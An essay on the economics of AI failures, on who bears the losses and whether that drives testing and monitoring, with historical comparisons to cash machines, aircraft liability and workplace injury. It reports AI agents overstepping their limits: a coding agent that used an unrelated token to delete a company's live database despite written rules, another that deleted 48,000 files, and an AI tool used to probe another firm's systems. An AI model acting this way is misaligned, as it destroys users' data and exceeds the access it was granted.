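# Why firms and customers who pay for AI failures test and monitor their systems, and where that incentive fails

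## Who pays when an AI system fails?

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write software, answer customers, place orders and move money, and these systems sometimes fail. A chatbot might promise a refund that does not exist, or a program with access to a company's files might delete them. Firms can test for such failures before deploying a system and monitor for them afterwards, but this takes money and skilled staff, and how much a firm spends depends partly on who would bear the loss from a failure. Economists who study accidents have long held that people take more care to prevent losses they would bear themselves than losses others would bear. If that holds for AI, firms will do a good deal of testing and monitoring without any law requiring it where failures would lose them money, but too little where someone else would bear the loss.

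A developer is a company that trains an AI model and sells it or gives access to it, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. A deployer uses a developer's model in its own product or operations, such as an airline that runs a chatbot on its website. A customer is anyone who pays for an AI system, so a company can be a developer's customer and also sell AI systems to customers of its own. An outsider is someone harmed by an AI system who has no contract with its developer or deployer, such as a person whose computer is hacked by another firm's AI program.

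Testing means looking for failures before a system goes on sale or starts a task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. In an evaluation, testers give a system set tasks and score the results, while in red-teaming, a group of people looks for weaknesses and adapts its attacks to the particular system. Monitoring means watching a system in use to detect and stop failures. A developer can spread the cost of a test over every customer who later uses the model. But monitoring costs money for as long as the system runs, and it often requires knowledge that only the deployer has, such as which of two databases holds the live records.

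### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent (a program that carries out actions on a computer as well as answering questions) deleted the company's live database. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud-hosting company, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on the social network X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

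Crane says the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where programmers try out changes, when it ran into a login credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway a command to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing warned him that it could also delete data. Railway's interface required no confirmation. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held both the live database and its backups.

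The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On Sunday, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored all the data within 30 minutes of stepping in, as Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the company keeps off-site copies against disasters and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Crane had announced a permanent loss, but the disruption lasted about two days. His original post remains the fullest account, but he wrote it while angry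 and before the recovery, and Railway contradicts part of it. Crane says customers had no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the sign-up steps did not make the right choice obvious.

Much of the press attention went to the agent's "confession". When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model will write a plausible explanation of almost anything on request. But Crane says the rules match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's, which suggests that written prohibitions on destructive commands were in place and did not prevent the deletion.

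Testing had not caught the problem either. Cooper first told Crane that this should not be possible and that Railway had "evals for this". Abdelwahab describes automated tests of that kind for Railway's in-house agent, but Cursor's agent used an older route into the system that lacked the usual safeguards. Monitoring could have helped only if something had delayed the command, because nobody can read an alert and intervene in nine seconds. Railway has since added roughly that kind of delay. Deletions sent by this route now wait 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them.

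| Party | Part in the incident | Cost that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Customer of Anysphere; deployer in its own operations | About two days without current data, the founder's working time, legal advice |
| Car rental companies | Customers of PocketOS | A Saturday without recent bookings; emergency work by hand |
| People collecting cars | Outsiders | Probably delay at the counter; nobody has published a count |
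| Railway | Host of the data | Bad publicity; staff time on the recovery and the repair |
| Anysphere | Vendor of the agent; deployer of Claude | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic | Developer of the model | Some bad publicity; Crane put off the question of its responsibility |

Neither Crane nor Leib mentions a refund or compensation from any of the three suppliers. Anysphere does not seem to have suffered much. In June SpaceX said it would buy the company for $60 billion, and the deal closed on 14 August, according to The New York Sun's *Grok Bot Is Better Than Its Name Suggests*. Any effect of one customer's complaint would be hard to detect in a price that large, even if the complaint reduced sales.

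### How the cost reaches a firm

An AI failure harms a firm most quickly when it damages the firm's own operations. The deletion harmed PocketOS within minutes, without anyone having to prove fault or file a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a first-party loss and separates it from legal liability to other people. The report's lead author works for a company that insures AI.

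An AI failure can cost a vendor customers and damage its reputation even when the vendor's own systems keep running. In April 2025, Anysphere's support chatbot made up a login policy to explain why users were being logged out. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records reports that users cancelled their subscriptions. The risk of failure also deters potential customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions.

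Publicity seems to matter a great deal on this route. When an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database in July 2025, the user complained publicly, and Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive responded with new safeguards, including automatic separation of development and live databases. Two deletions at Railway allow a closer comparison. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported on the company's support forum, in *Postgress volume lost*, having deleted the wrong volume with the same command. No AI was involved. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the command bypassed the 48-hour safeguard on the company's dashboard. Railway extended the safeguard within days of Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views, and Railway (2026) said in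 its changelog that the agent's deletion prompted the change.

Both complaints concerned the same defect, but a repair followed only the one that drew wide attention. This suggests that the attention prompted the repair but doesn't prove it, because Cooper told Leib that improvements were already in development. The repair protects only data on Railway. In September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

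Customers may also demand refunds or argue that the vendor broke its contract. PocketOS faced this problem on a small scale after it restored the old backup, because its payment system kept billing its newest customers, whose accounts no longer existed. Trout and colleagues recount a more famous case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline had to honour the discount.

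Lawsuits depend on liability, a legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, a firm has this duty only if it took too little care. A court might ask whether a sensible hosting company would let a single command erase a live database without confirmation. Under strict liability, the firm pays however careful it was. American law commonly treats blasting this way, so a demolition company pays for a neighbour's broken windows even if it followed every safety rule. Crane said he had contacted lawyers. The outcome of such a claim depends heavily on the contract, which may cap what a supplier owes.

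Regulators can fine a firm for breaking a rule even if nobody has lost anything. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both carry penalties, and Bengio and colleagues list them among the laws that require some sharing of information about AI risks. A fine may make a developer more careful, but the money goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate a rental company that lost a Saturday's business to an AI failure.

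Insurance can make a careless firm pay before anything goes wrong, because an insurer that expects more claims from the firm can charge it a higher premium. This works only if the insurer knows about the AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention the risk nor charge for it. A payout is also uncertain. Insurers write cyber policies with an intruder in mind, and Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that these policies may not cover a loss caused by an agent using valid credentials, as happened at PocketOS.

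### Costs that miss the people who could have acted

PocketOS paid for the deletion and could have guarded against it by keeping a recent backup with another company or keeping the token off the machine where the agent worked. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread that the user sungkhum opened about Crane's post, one customer reported adding a separate backup after reading the post. Nobody had ordered this precaution, but the customer could picture paying for the next deletion.

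The rental companies, by contrast, had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway and had no say over where PocketOS stored its tokens. They can pass some of their loss back to PocketOS by leaving or claiming compensation, and PocketOS can try to pass it on to its suppliers, but each step passes on only part of the loss. A person who waited an hour for a car can complain only to the rental company, and that complaint will never reach Anysphere.

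That hour at the counter is an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who had no part in the decision and aren't compensated. A clearer case later involved Railway itself. The founder of Primcloud, a competing cloud company, accused a Railway employee of trying to break into its systems, and Inc. Russia reports that the employee had been running an AI tool built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The employee admitted involvement but denied any ill intent. Cooper apologised and banned such tests on outside organisations unless a person controls them by hand. Primcloud's founder had not announced a lawsuit. Unless he sues or Railway offers to pay, Primcloud will bear whatever it spent investigating the attempt.

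Tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss, and it is easy to overlook because the loss has not happened yet. An agent might tidy files correctly ten thousand times and then wipe the only copy of a hospital's records. Until then, a manager who judges by experience would have seen only good results. PocketOS came fairly close to this kind of loss, since without Railway's off-site copies it would have lost three months of its customers' records. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting worse, and their examples run from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

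A firm may also know about a risk and be able to reduce it, but do little because someone else will pay for the loss. Taking less care for this reason is called moral hazard. For example, a company has less reason to keep a second backup if its insurer promises to cover the full cost of any deleted data.

The argument for relying on self-interest assumes only that those who pay for an AI system's failures will look for them until further searching costs them more than it saves them. Many failures may still go unfound because finding them would be too expensive. The payer also considers only its own savings. Suppose a vendor expects another $10,000 of testing to prevent $4,000 in losses for itself and $50,000 for its customers. If the customers can't recover their losses from the vendor, it will not run the tests.

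## Why would a firm that bears the loss pay for testing and monitoring?

The vendor that turned down $10,000 of tests was deciding about a single batch. If a firm makes the same comparison for each further batch, how much it tests will depend on how fast testing reduces the losses and how much of those losses the firm would bear.

Economists describe such a firm as choosing how much to spend on testing and monitoring so that its total cost is as low as possible. That cost is x + s × (remaining loss), where x is the firm's yearly spending on testing and monitoring and s is its share of the remaining loss. A firm with s = 1 pays for the entire remaining loss, while one with s = 0.25 pays for a quarter and leaves the rest to its customers or to outsiders.

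### A worked example

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that handles orders. The figures here are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year. Without testing or monitoring, the company expects to lose 200 to failures. This is an average over good and bad years, so a 1% chance of losing 20,000 would also count as 200. If the company spends x on testing and monitoring, the expected loss falls to 200/(1 + x/20).

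The first 20 of spending halves the loss, from 200 to 100. The next 20 cuts it to about 67, and another 20 cuts it to 50. The savings shrink because testers tend to find the common and obvious faults first. A company that bears the whole loss would pay for the first 20, which saves it 100, and for the second, which saves about 33, but not for all of the third, which saves only about 17.

The exact stopping point is where one more dollar of spending saves the company one dollar. With this formula, that happens when (1 + x/20)² = 10s, or x = 20(√(10s) − 1).

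| Company's share of the loss (s) | Spending | Remaining loss | Company's own bill | Spending plus remaining loss, whoever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 63 | 106 | 106 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 126 | 43 | 138 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 200 | 20 | 200 |

Even the company that pays for all the losses accepts a loss of 63, because reducing it to 20 would raise its spending by 137, to 180, and save only 43. A failure at such a company is therefore weak evidence that it was careless.

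The company that bears 10% of the loss does no testing. Its first dollar of testing would prevent ten dollars of loss, but only one of those ten is its own, so it would break even on that dollar and lose money on the next. If it spent 43 on testing, it and everyone else affected would together be better off by 94.

The formula also makes testing look easier to start than it usually is, because it assumes the company can buy testing a dollar at a time. In practice, someone has to build a test environment before the first test can run. If the company bears 25% of the loss, testing lowers its bill only from 50 to 43, so a set-up cost of 7 would be enough to deter it from testing. A company that bears the full loss would save 94, so it would still test despite the same set-up cost.

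The example suggests that a company's spending on testing can be a very poor guide to how safe its AI is. If tests were only a fifth as effective, the remaining loss would be 200/(1 + x/100). The company that bears the whole loss would then spend about 41, almost the same as before, but the remaining loss would be about 141 instead of 63. If tests were a tenth as effective, it would spend nothing.

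### The same calculation in computer security

Firms face a similar choice when they decide how much to spend on keeping hackers out. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. It starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and the cost of a breach. If there is a 50% chance of an attack, 40% of attacks succeed and a breach costs $1 million, the expected loss is $200,000.

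In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm can spend money to make an attack less likely to succeed. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no amount makes a vulnerable system perfectly secure. The firm picks the spending that minimises its own total cost. Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, this is never more than about 37% of the expected loss, and usually much less. The company in the worked example spends about 22% when it bears the whole loss. Under the formula used in that example, the figure can't exceed 25%, however large the loss.

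*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later restatement of the model, reports that mathematicians have extended the 37% limit to many other curves, but that other researchers have shown it does not always hold. The limit therefore applies to AI testing only if extra testing reduces losses in a similar pattern. It also covers only the firm's own costs. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later added the costs that a breach imposes on other people, which raises the amount that would be best for society to spend but gives the firm no new reason to spend it. The same gap exists between a company with s = 1 and one with a smaller share.

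More danger doesn't always justify more spending. Gordon and Loeb show that the best level of spending can rise with vulnerability and then fall, because a very vulnerable system may cost too much to protect. Spending can also fall because the first few steps remove most of the risk. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an imaginary appliance maker that protects its databases in steps of $1 million. It spends $4 million on a $100 million database with a 20% chance of a breach, but only $3 million on one of equal value with an 80% chance, because the example assumes that spending reduces the risk much faster on a badly protected database. The first $3 million cuts the expected loss on the riskier database from $80 million to about $1.3 million, and a fourth million would save only about $0.6 million, less than it costs.

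Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out a firm's option to keep an unreliable AI agent away from important work. It also treats the cost of a breach as fixed, whereas monitoring an AI system often makes failures smaller. An alert might stop an agent after ten wrong orders instead of ten thousand. This second difference doesn't change the basic calculation, because the firm saves money whether failures become rarer or cheaper.

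The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model judges gambles by their average result. It values an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000 the same as an even chance of gaining $40,000 or $60,000, because both average a $50,000 gain. Gordon and Loeb consider this unrealistic for catastrophic losses, which people would pay extra to avoid, and they exclude such losses from the model.

### Future sales

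A vendor may owe a customer nothing for a failure and still lose the customer. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler analysed this kind of incentive in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), where buyers can judge a product's quality only after buying it. The seller can save money once by cutting corners, but its buyers will leave when they find out. It will keep quality up if the future profit from those buyers is worth more than the saving.

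The threat of losing customers gives a seller a reason to maintain quality only if it profits from those customers. A seller whose price just covers its costs loses nothing when a customer leaves, so Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers have to pay somewhat more than cost to get reliable quality.

Suppose a vendor earns $100,000 a year in profit from an AI product and could save $150,000 once by skipping some tests. If the profit would continue indefinitely and the vendor discounts future money at 10% a year, the profit is worth $1 million today. The vendor would lose more than it saved if customers were certain to discover a fault the tests would have caught and leave. But if there is only a 10% chance that they discover it and blame the vendor, the expected loss is $100,000, which is less than the vendor saves by skipping the tests.

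Buyers of AI systems often can't see failures or trace them to a seller. A firm that uses AI to screen job applications never meets the good applicants the system rejected, so it may be satisfied with a bad product. Even when a failure is obvious, as with the PocketOS deletion, customers may not know which of several suppliers to blame.

Commenters on the essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argued about this. One said that businesses track revenue in great detail, so a firm would soon notice many customers leaving and look into the cause. Another replied that firms find it extremely hard to trace a change in revenue to a particular fault, that switching is often expensive, and that buyers rarely have more than a few comparable products. The second commenter had seen companies catch more bugs in payment and registration pages, which they watch closely, than elsewhere. This is one person's experience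 of ordinary software, but it fits Klein and Leffler's account, since faults on those pages show up quickly in sales.

Reputation can also make a vendor's share of the loss larger than 1. A chatbot's offensive joke may do the user little harm but lose the vendor a lot of business. In the worked example, a vendor with s = 2 would spend about 69 and leave a loss of about 45. But a vendor that worries mainly about publicity will look hardest for failures that would embarrass it, which may not be the ones that do the most damage.

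### Applying the argument to AI

Robin Hanson, an economics professor, has used this reasoning to argue against drastic limits on AI. In *AI risk, again*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2023) answered people who thought that systems like ChatGPT might have killed everyone. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which disagrees with him, quotes his prediction that the transition to an economy dominated by AI will take roughly a decade. Hanson thought this was long enough for ordinary testing of big computer systems to reveal problems with alignment, how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users want.

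Hanson gave a fuller version the next month in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expects many organisations to supply AI systems and compete for customers. He argues that makers and customers roughly choose the values a system acts on, can see those values in its everyday behaviour, and can test them in unusual situations. When they get alignment wrong, they mostly bear the loss themselves, so both have good reason to test and monitor often. He adds that suppliers usually do this already, because it is cheap and because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause.

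Hanson doesn't claim that firms will catch everything. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners, and thinks such failures usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. He also accepts that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat in ways customers can't see, though he considers this rare. Where failures do more harm to outsiders, he would extend liability.

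The cost argument alone doesn't show that ordinary market incentives would be enough to produce aligned AI. Some people make this stronger claim because they expect companies to solve alignment while making products that people want to buy, without any need for government intervention. Even with the best possible incentive, the company in the worked example leaves almost a third of the original loss in place. That might be tolerable if the remaining failures are wrong refunds, but not if one of them could be a disaster.

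Hanson assumes that testing is cheap but gives no figures. If testing were expensive relative to what it finds, even a firm that bore every loss would do little of it. He also groups makers and customers together as the people who pay for failures, but if an AI system deletes a customer's records, the customer may bear nearly all the loss. The customer then has a strong reason to monitor, while the maker, which knows the system best, may have little reason to test.

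Some of Hanson's readers doubted that makers choose a system's values at all. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that current technology was nowhere near capable of this. Another replied that GPT-4 behaved much as its makers intended, especially compared with reports of the model before they trained it with human feedback. The PocketOS deletion suggests both readers were partly right. The agent was useful enough for a small company to rely on, but it ignored written rules against destructive commands.

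The sharpest disagreement concerns an AI system that improves itself very quickly and ends up with goals that nobody intended. Hanson, quoted in the *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* discussion, puts the chance of this at much less than 1%, partly because owners who heavily test and monitor a powerful and profitable system would probably notice such a change. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answered that organisations in 2023 had no good measure of a model's dangerous qualities and nothing to stop a training run automatically if those qualities appeared. Both sides could agree that an owner would want to know about such a change, but they differ over whether the owner would find out in time.

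### A developer that pays for none of the accidents

Even a developer that bears no direct loss may have some reason to make its model safer, because customers will pay more for a safer one. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes a developer that sells access to one model to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic setup, the agencies bear the whole cost of these accidents and the developer bears none.

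The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency then decides whether to do more safety work of its own. If the developer has already done as much as an agency would want, the agency adds nothing. The curve relating spending to accident costs is mathematically identical to one Gordon and Loeb used, so each agency's decision closely resembles the one in the worked example.

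Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit through bargaining. Suppose extra training would save each of ten agencies $10,000 and the developer could recover 30% of this through higher fees. It would earn $30,000 from work worth $100,000, so it would not do the work if it cost $50,000. The agencies would gain by paying for the work together, but each one negotiates with the developer separately.

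Tsoy's result is theoretical and depends on the curves he chose. It covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The spending in his model is mainly for collecting data and training the AI system on it, so it includes the cost of fixing faults as well as finding them. A company that tests its system but can't afford to repair it gets little from the tests.

### What the payer must be able to do

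The argument works well only if whoever pays for a failure can see it, reduce it and afford it, and is also the one harmed.

A firm can act only on the losses it knows about. If the company in the worked example bore the full loss but recognised only a quarter of it, it would expect to lose 50 and would spend 12, exactly as if it bore a quarter of the loss. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, which summarises a September 2019 interview, reports that Hanson expects concrete signs of trouble to appear before it is too late. But he warns in his Quillette essay that an AI system may become freer to serve its own ends when its owners can't easily follow its work, as managers do when shareholders are far away. He says that economic research so far doesn't support the idea that this problem gets worse as AI becomes more intelligent than people. A system may also pass its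 tests and fail later.

A firm or customer that pays for AI failures may see a problem but be unable to do much about it. If it can neither fix the system nor limit the damage, it can only stop using the system. Deployers often can't retrain the model they use, but they can restrict its permissions, keep backups and watch what it does. PocketOS's car rental customers could at least have kept their own copies of the bookings.

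A payer that can't cover a whole loss will tend to ignore the part it can't pay. Suppose a company has $5 million and faces a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, but the company can lose only the $5 million it has, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. If it considers only that loss, it will spend on testing and monitoring as though the possible damage were $5 million.

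When a failure hurts someone other than the firm, the firm bears the loss only if that person notices the harm, works out who caused it and has some way of making the firm pay.

These weaknesses compound. In the worked example, a company that recognised all of its failures and bore their full cost would spend 43. It would spend 12 if it recognised half of them and bore half the cost of each, and about 2 if it could also pay only half of what it owed.

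## Did firms and customers in other industries take more care when they bore the cost?

In the worked example, the company tests more as its share of the loss rises, but the formula guarantees that result. Real firms and customers might respond less, or not at all. To find out, researchers need a case where the share differed between places, or changed on a known date while most other things stayed the same.

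### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

In the early 1990s, bank customers sometimes found cash-machine withdrawals on their statements that they had not made. In the United States, the bank usually bore the loss. A court had believed a customer who denied making a withdrawal over bank experts who insisted she had, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. In Britain, banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told complaining customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

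In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson wrote that the American rule had helped promote security technologies such as encryption and video. He thought the British practice had made banks complacent. Bank employees who stole a customer's card and PIN tended to use cash machines in the customer's neighbourhood. The banks assumed a computer fault would scatter false withdrawals across the country, so they took the local pattern as a sign that customers had been careless. Branch staff sent complainants away and nobody kept central records, so the banks could not monitor patterns of fraud. Dishonest employees also had less to fear, since their employer would blame the customer.

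In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During a lawsuit against the banks, the figure rose in stages to 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed that it was 1 in 10,000, or about 300 a day.

Anderson's comparison of the two countries is largely anecdotal. The plaintiffs in that lawsuit had hired him as an expert, and he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature. In *ATMs prior to Chip and PIN*, the plaintiffs' barrister puts the number of actual and potential plaintiffs at about 2,000 and recalls that one bank had issued the same PIN to all its customers. This kind of evidence can show how thefts happened, but Anderson gives no fraud rates to show whether American banks suffered fewer of them. American banks also had weaknesses. At least 1,000 of them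 processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of these processing centres had installed a security module, a locked device that hides PINs and encryption keys from the bank's programmers.

Anderson reports that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. This counters the common worry that dishonest customers might complain all the time if banks had to refund everyone who complained.

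A bank may also buy security equipment mainly to win disputes. In a later paper, *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson argues that many security systems serve to shed liability at least as much as to reduce risk, and that banks use them to transfer liability to customers. A bank's spending on security is therefore an unreliable measure of how much care it takes.

British banks eventually limited customers' liability for disputed cash-machine withdrawals to £50, according to Anderson's *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems*. Comparing the number of false withdrawals before and after that change would give better evidence than the comparison between countries.

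It is also unclear whether customers who bore the loss could have prevented much of it. They had no control over theft by bank staff, and even their own duties could be hard to understand. Becker, Hutchings and colleagues, in *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement*, examined 30 bank contracts from 25 countries and found that most of the terms were too vague to understand.

### Old aircraft and their owners

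A 1994 American law, the General Aviation Revitalization Act, provides a much better test. Until then, people could sue a maker of small aircraft over any plane it had ever built. The average small plane was more than 24 years old, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The act ended manufacturers' liability for planes that were more than 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats, which immediately included about 65% of small aircraft. If one of these planes crashed, its owner could no longer recover the loss from the maker.

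Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this law in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008) to test whether pilots and owners took more care once they bore more of the loss. Such tests are usually difficult because the maker and the user can both prevent accidents. When more of the loss moves to the user, the user takes more care and the maker takes less, so accidents could rise or fall. But a manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents fell suddenly among older planes, the cause was probably a change in how people flew and maintained them.

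Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 planes from a register of more than 210,000 and followed them from 1982 to 2003. They adjusted for each plane's age, model, year of manufacture and approved uses. In an average year, about 0.7% of planes had an accident.

| Comparison | Estimated change in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18, before and after the 1994 law | 11% lower |
| Planes turning 18 after 1994 | 12% lower |
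| Planes aged 19 and planes aged 17 | About 15% lower, but not statistically significant |
| Planes over 18, before and after an imaginary law in 1987 | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant |

The imaginary law is a check on the method. If accidents had also fallen among older planes after 1987, something other than liability would probably explain the later fall. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, and rises to 19%, for example, if the calculation assumes that risk changes in a straight line with age. The published version (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) reached the same conclusion, and Tabarrok gives its figure as 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

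Part of the improvement came from using the planes differently. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two thirds, though it had made up only 13% of hours before. Total hours flown may have fallen too, but the data were too coarse to tell.

Pilots and owners also seem to have taken more precautions after the law. Accident records show whether the crew wore seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected, but planes that crash are not typical of all planes. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should strike careful and careless pilots more evenly. In this group, the share of possible precautions that pilots and owners had taken rose by about 10%, and inspections rose by 14.5%.

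Pilots already had a strong reason to avoid fatal crashes, no matter who could sue afterwards. Helland and Tabarrok therefore expected the law to matter mainly for minor accidents, and in their 2008 paper they found a fall only in those. They estimated that fall at nearly 100%, which they thought was too large. They also converted the overall fall in accidents into about 58 fewer deaths a year, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell along with the rest. In the published version, both minor and major accidents fell where mechanical failure played no part, and these are the accidents a pilot can do most to prevent.

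The study doesn't measure how the law affected manufacturers. A company that can't be sued over a plane more than 18 years old has less reason to design parts that stay safe for 25 years. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against applying the result too widely, because aviation is heavily regulated and buyers have plenty of safety information.

Putting more of the cost on manufacturers can make flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that this reduced sales of new planes by 90%, and that the accident rate rose by 25–35% because people kept flying old ones. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. If something other than liability caused part of the fall in sales, liability did less harm than they estimate.

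Pilots' associations lobbied for the 1994 law even though it took away their members' right to sue. They worried that manufacturers were leaving the business, and apparently valued a supply of new planes more than the right to sue.

### Injuries at work

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays people injured at work, whoever was at fault. Employers pay the premiums, and large firms gain more than small ones from preventing accidents. A large firm's premium closely follows its own accident record, and some large firms pay claims directly. A small firm's premium depends much less on its own record, so it saves little by preventing an accident.

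Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with new government data on deaths at work. They estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Their results suggest that employers' incentive to prevent deaths outweighed any tendency of insured workers to take less care.

The 20% figure is an extrapolation. Every American state had a workers' compensation law by 1982, so the researchers could compare higher benefits with lower ones but not observe workplaces in a state with no benefits. States with generous benefits may also have differed in other ways that affected safety. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the aviation study, where the law changed on a known date.

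Employers would have some reason to prevent injuries even without this insurance, because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Econlib's *Job Safety* puts the extra pay at about $245 billion a year in 2004 dollars, or 5% of all wages. An employer that makes a job safer can pay less for it if workers know about the improvement. Viscusi and Moore's 20% would be in addition to whatever safety this incentive already produced.

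Employers also recover part of their premiums by paying lower wages, but they still have an incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a large firm pays $1 million a year in premiums and recovers all of it through lower wages. If it prevents enough accidents to reduce its premiums to $800,000, it gains $200,000 a year until wages adjust. Similarly, a software vendor that raises its prices to cover expected refunds would still gain by making fewer refunds.

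### Whether liability adds much to lost sales

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that if manufacturers are already careful because they fear losing customers, the threat of lawsuits from those customers may do little to make them more careful.

Polinsky and Shavell give several examples of products that lost buyers after a safety scare. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. It recovered to 24% after the manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996, when bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, although a later study blamed the drivers. The Audi case suggests that customers react to what they believe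 is wrong with a product, and they may be mistaken.

These examples show that a dangerous product can be very costly for its seller, but they provide less evidence that sellers test more beforehand as a result. The examples also involve deaths and frightening accidents that made the news. Polinsky and Shavell accept that sales may barely fall if a harm is small, rare, hidden, slow to appear or hard to trace to a product. They expect the market to work best for widely sold products, which attract journalists and regulators, and less well for products such as a space heater from a small local firm.

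Liability could fill some of these gaps. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. If buyers don't understand the shield's value, fear of a lawsuit may be the manufacturer's only reason to include it. A trial may also publicise a danger that nobody outside the company knew about. But a court may be no better than buyers or regulators at recognising that the shield is worth having.

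Researchers have used accident records from the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits became much more common in the United States, to judge how much liability adds to safety. George Priest, a law professor, found no sign that the lawsuits had reduced accident rates. His figures covered broad categories of accidents, many of which had nothing to do with defective products, so they could have hidden a small improvement. Two other researchers studied small aircraft, whose makers' spending on liability and legal defence grew about ninefold. They found no fall in fatal accidents that they could link to the increase.

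According to Polinsky and Shavell, lawsuits also cost more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products that also face strong regulation. They think the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures people who aren't its customers, such as fishermen whose waters it pollutes with oil, because those people can't respond by buying less from the firm.

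In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky called this evidence "surprisingly scant". They objected that the studies of deterrence compare strict liability with negligence, while Polinsky and Shavell question whether manufacturers should face any liability to customers. The objection is serious because Americans could already sue manufacturers for negligence before courts developed strict product liability in the 1960s. A study of the later growth in lawsuits therefore can't show what manufacturers would do if customers could no longer sue, although it can show that more liability had little effect.

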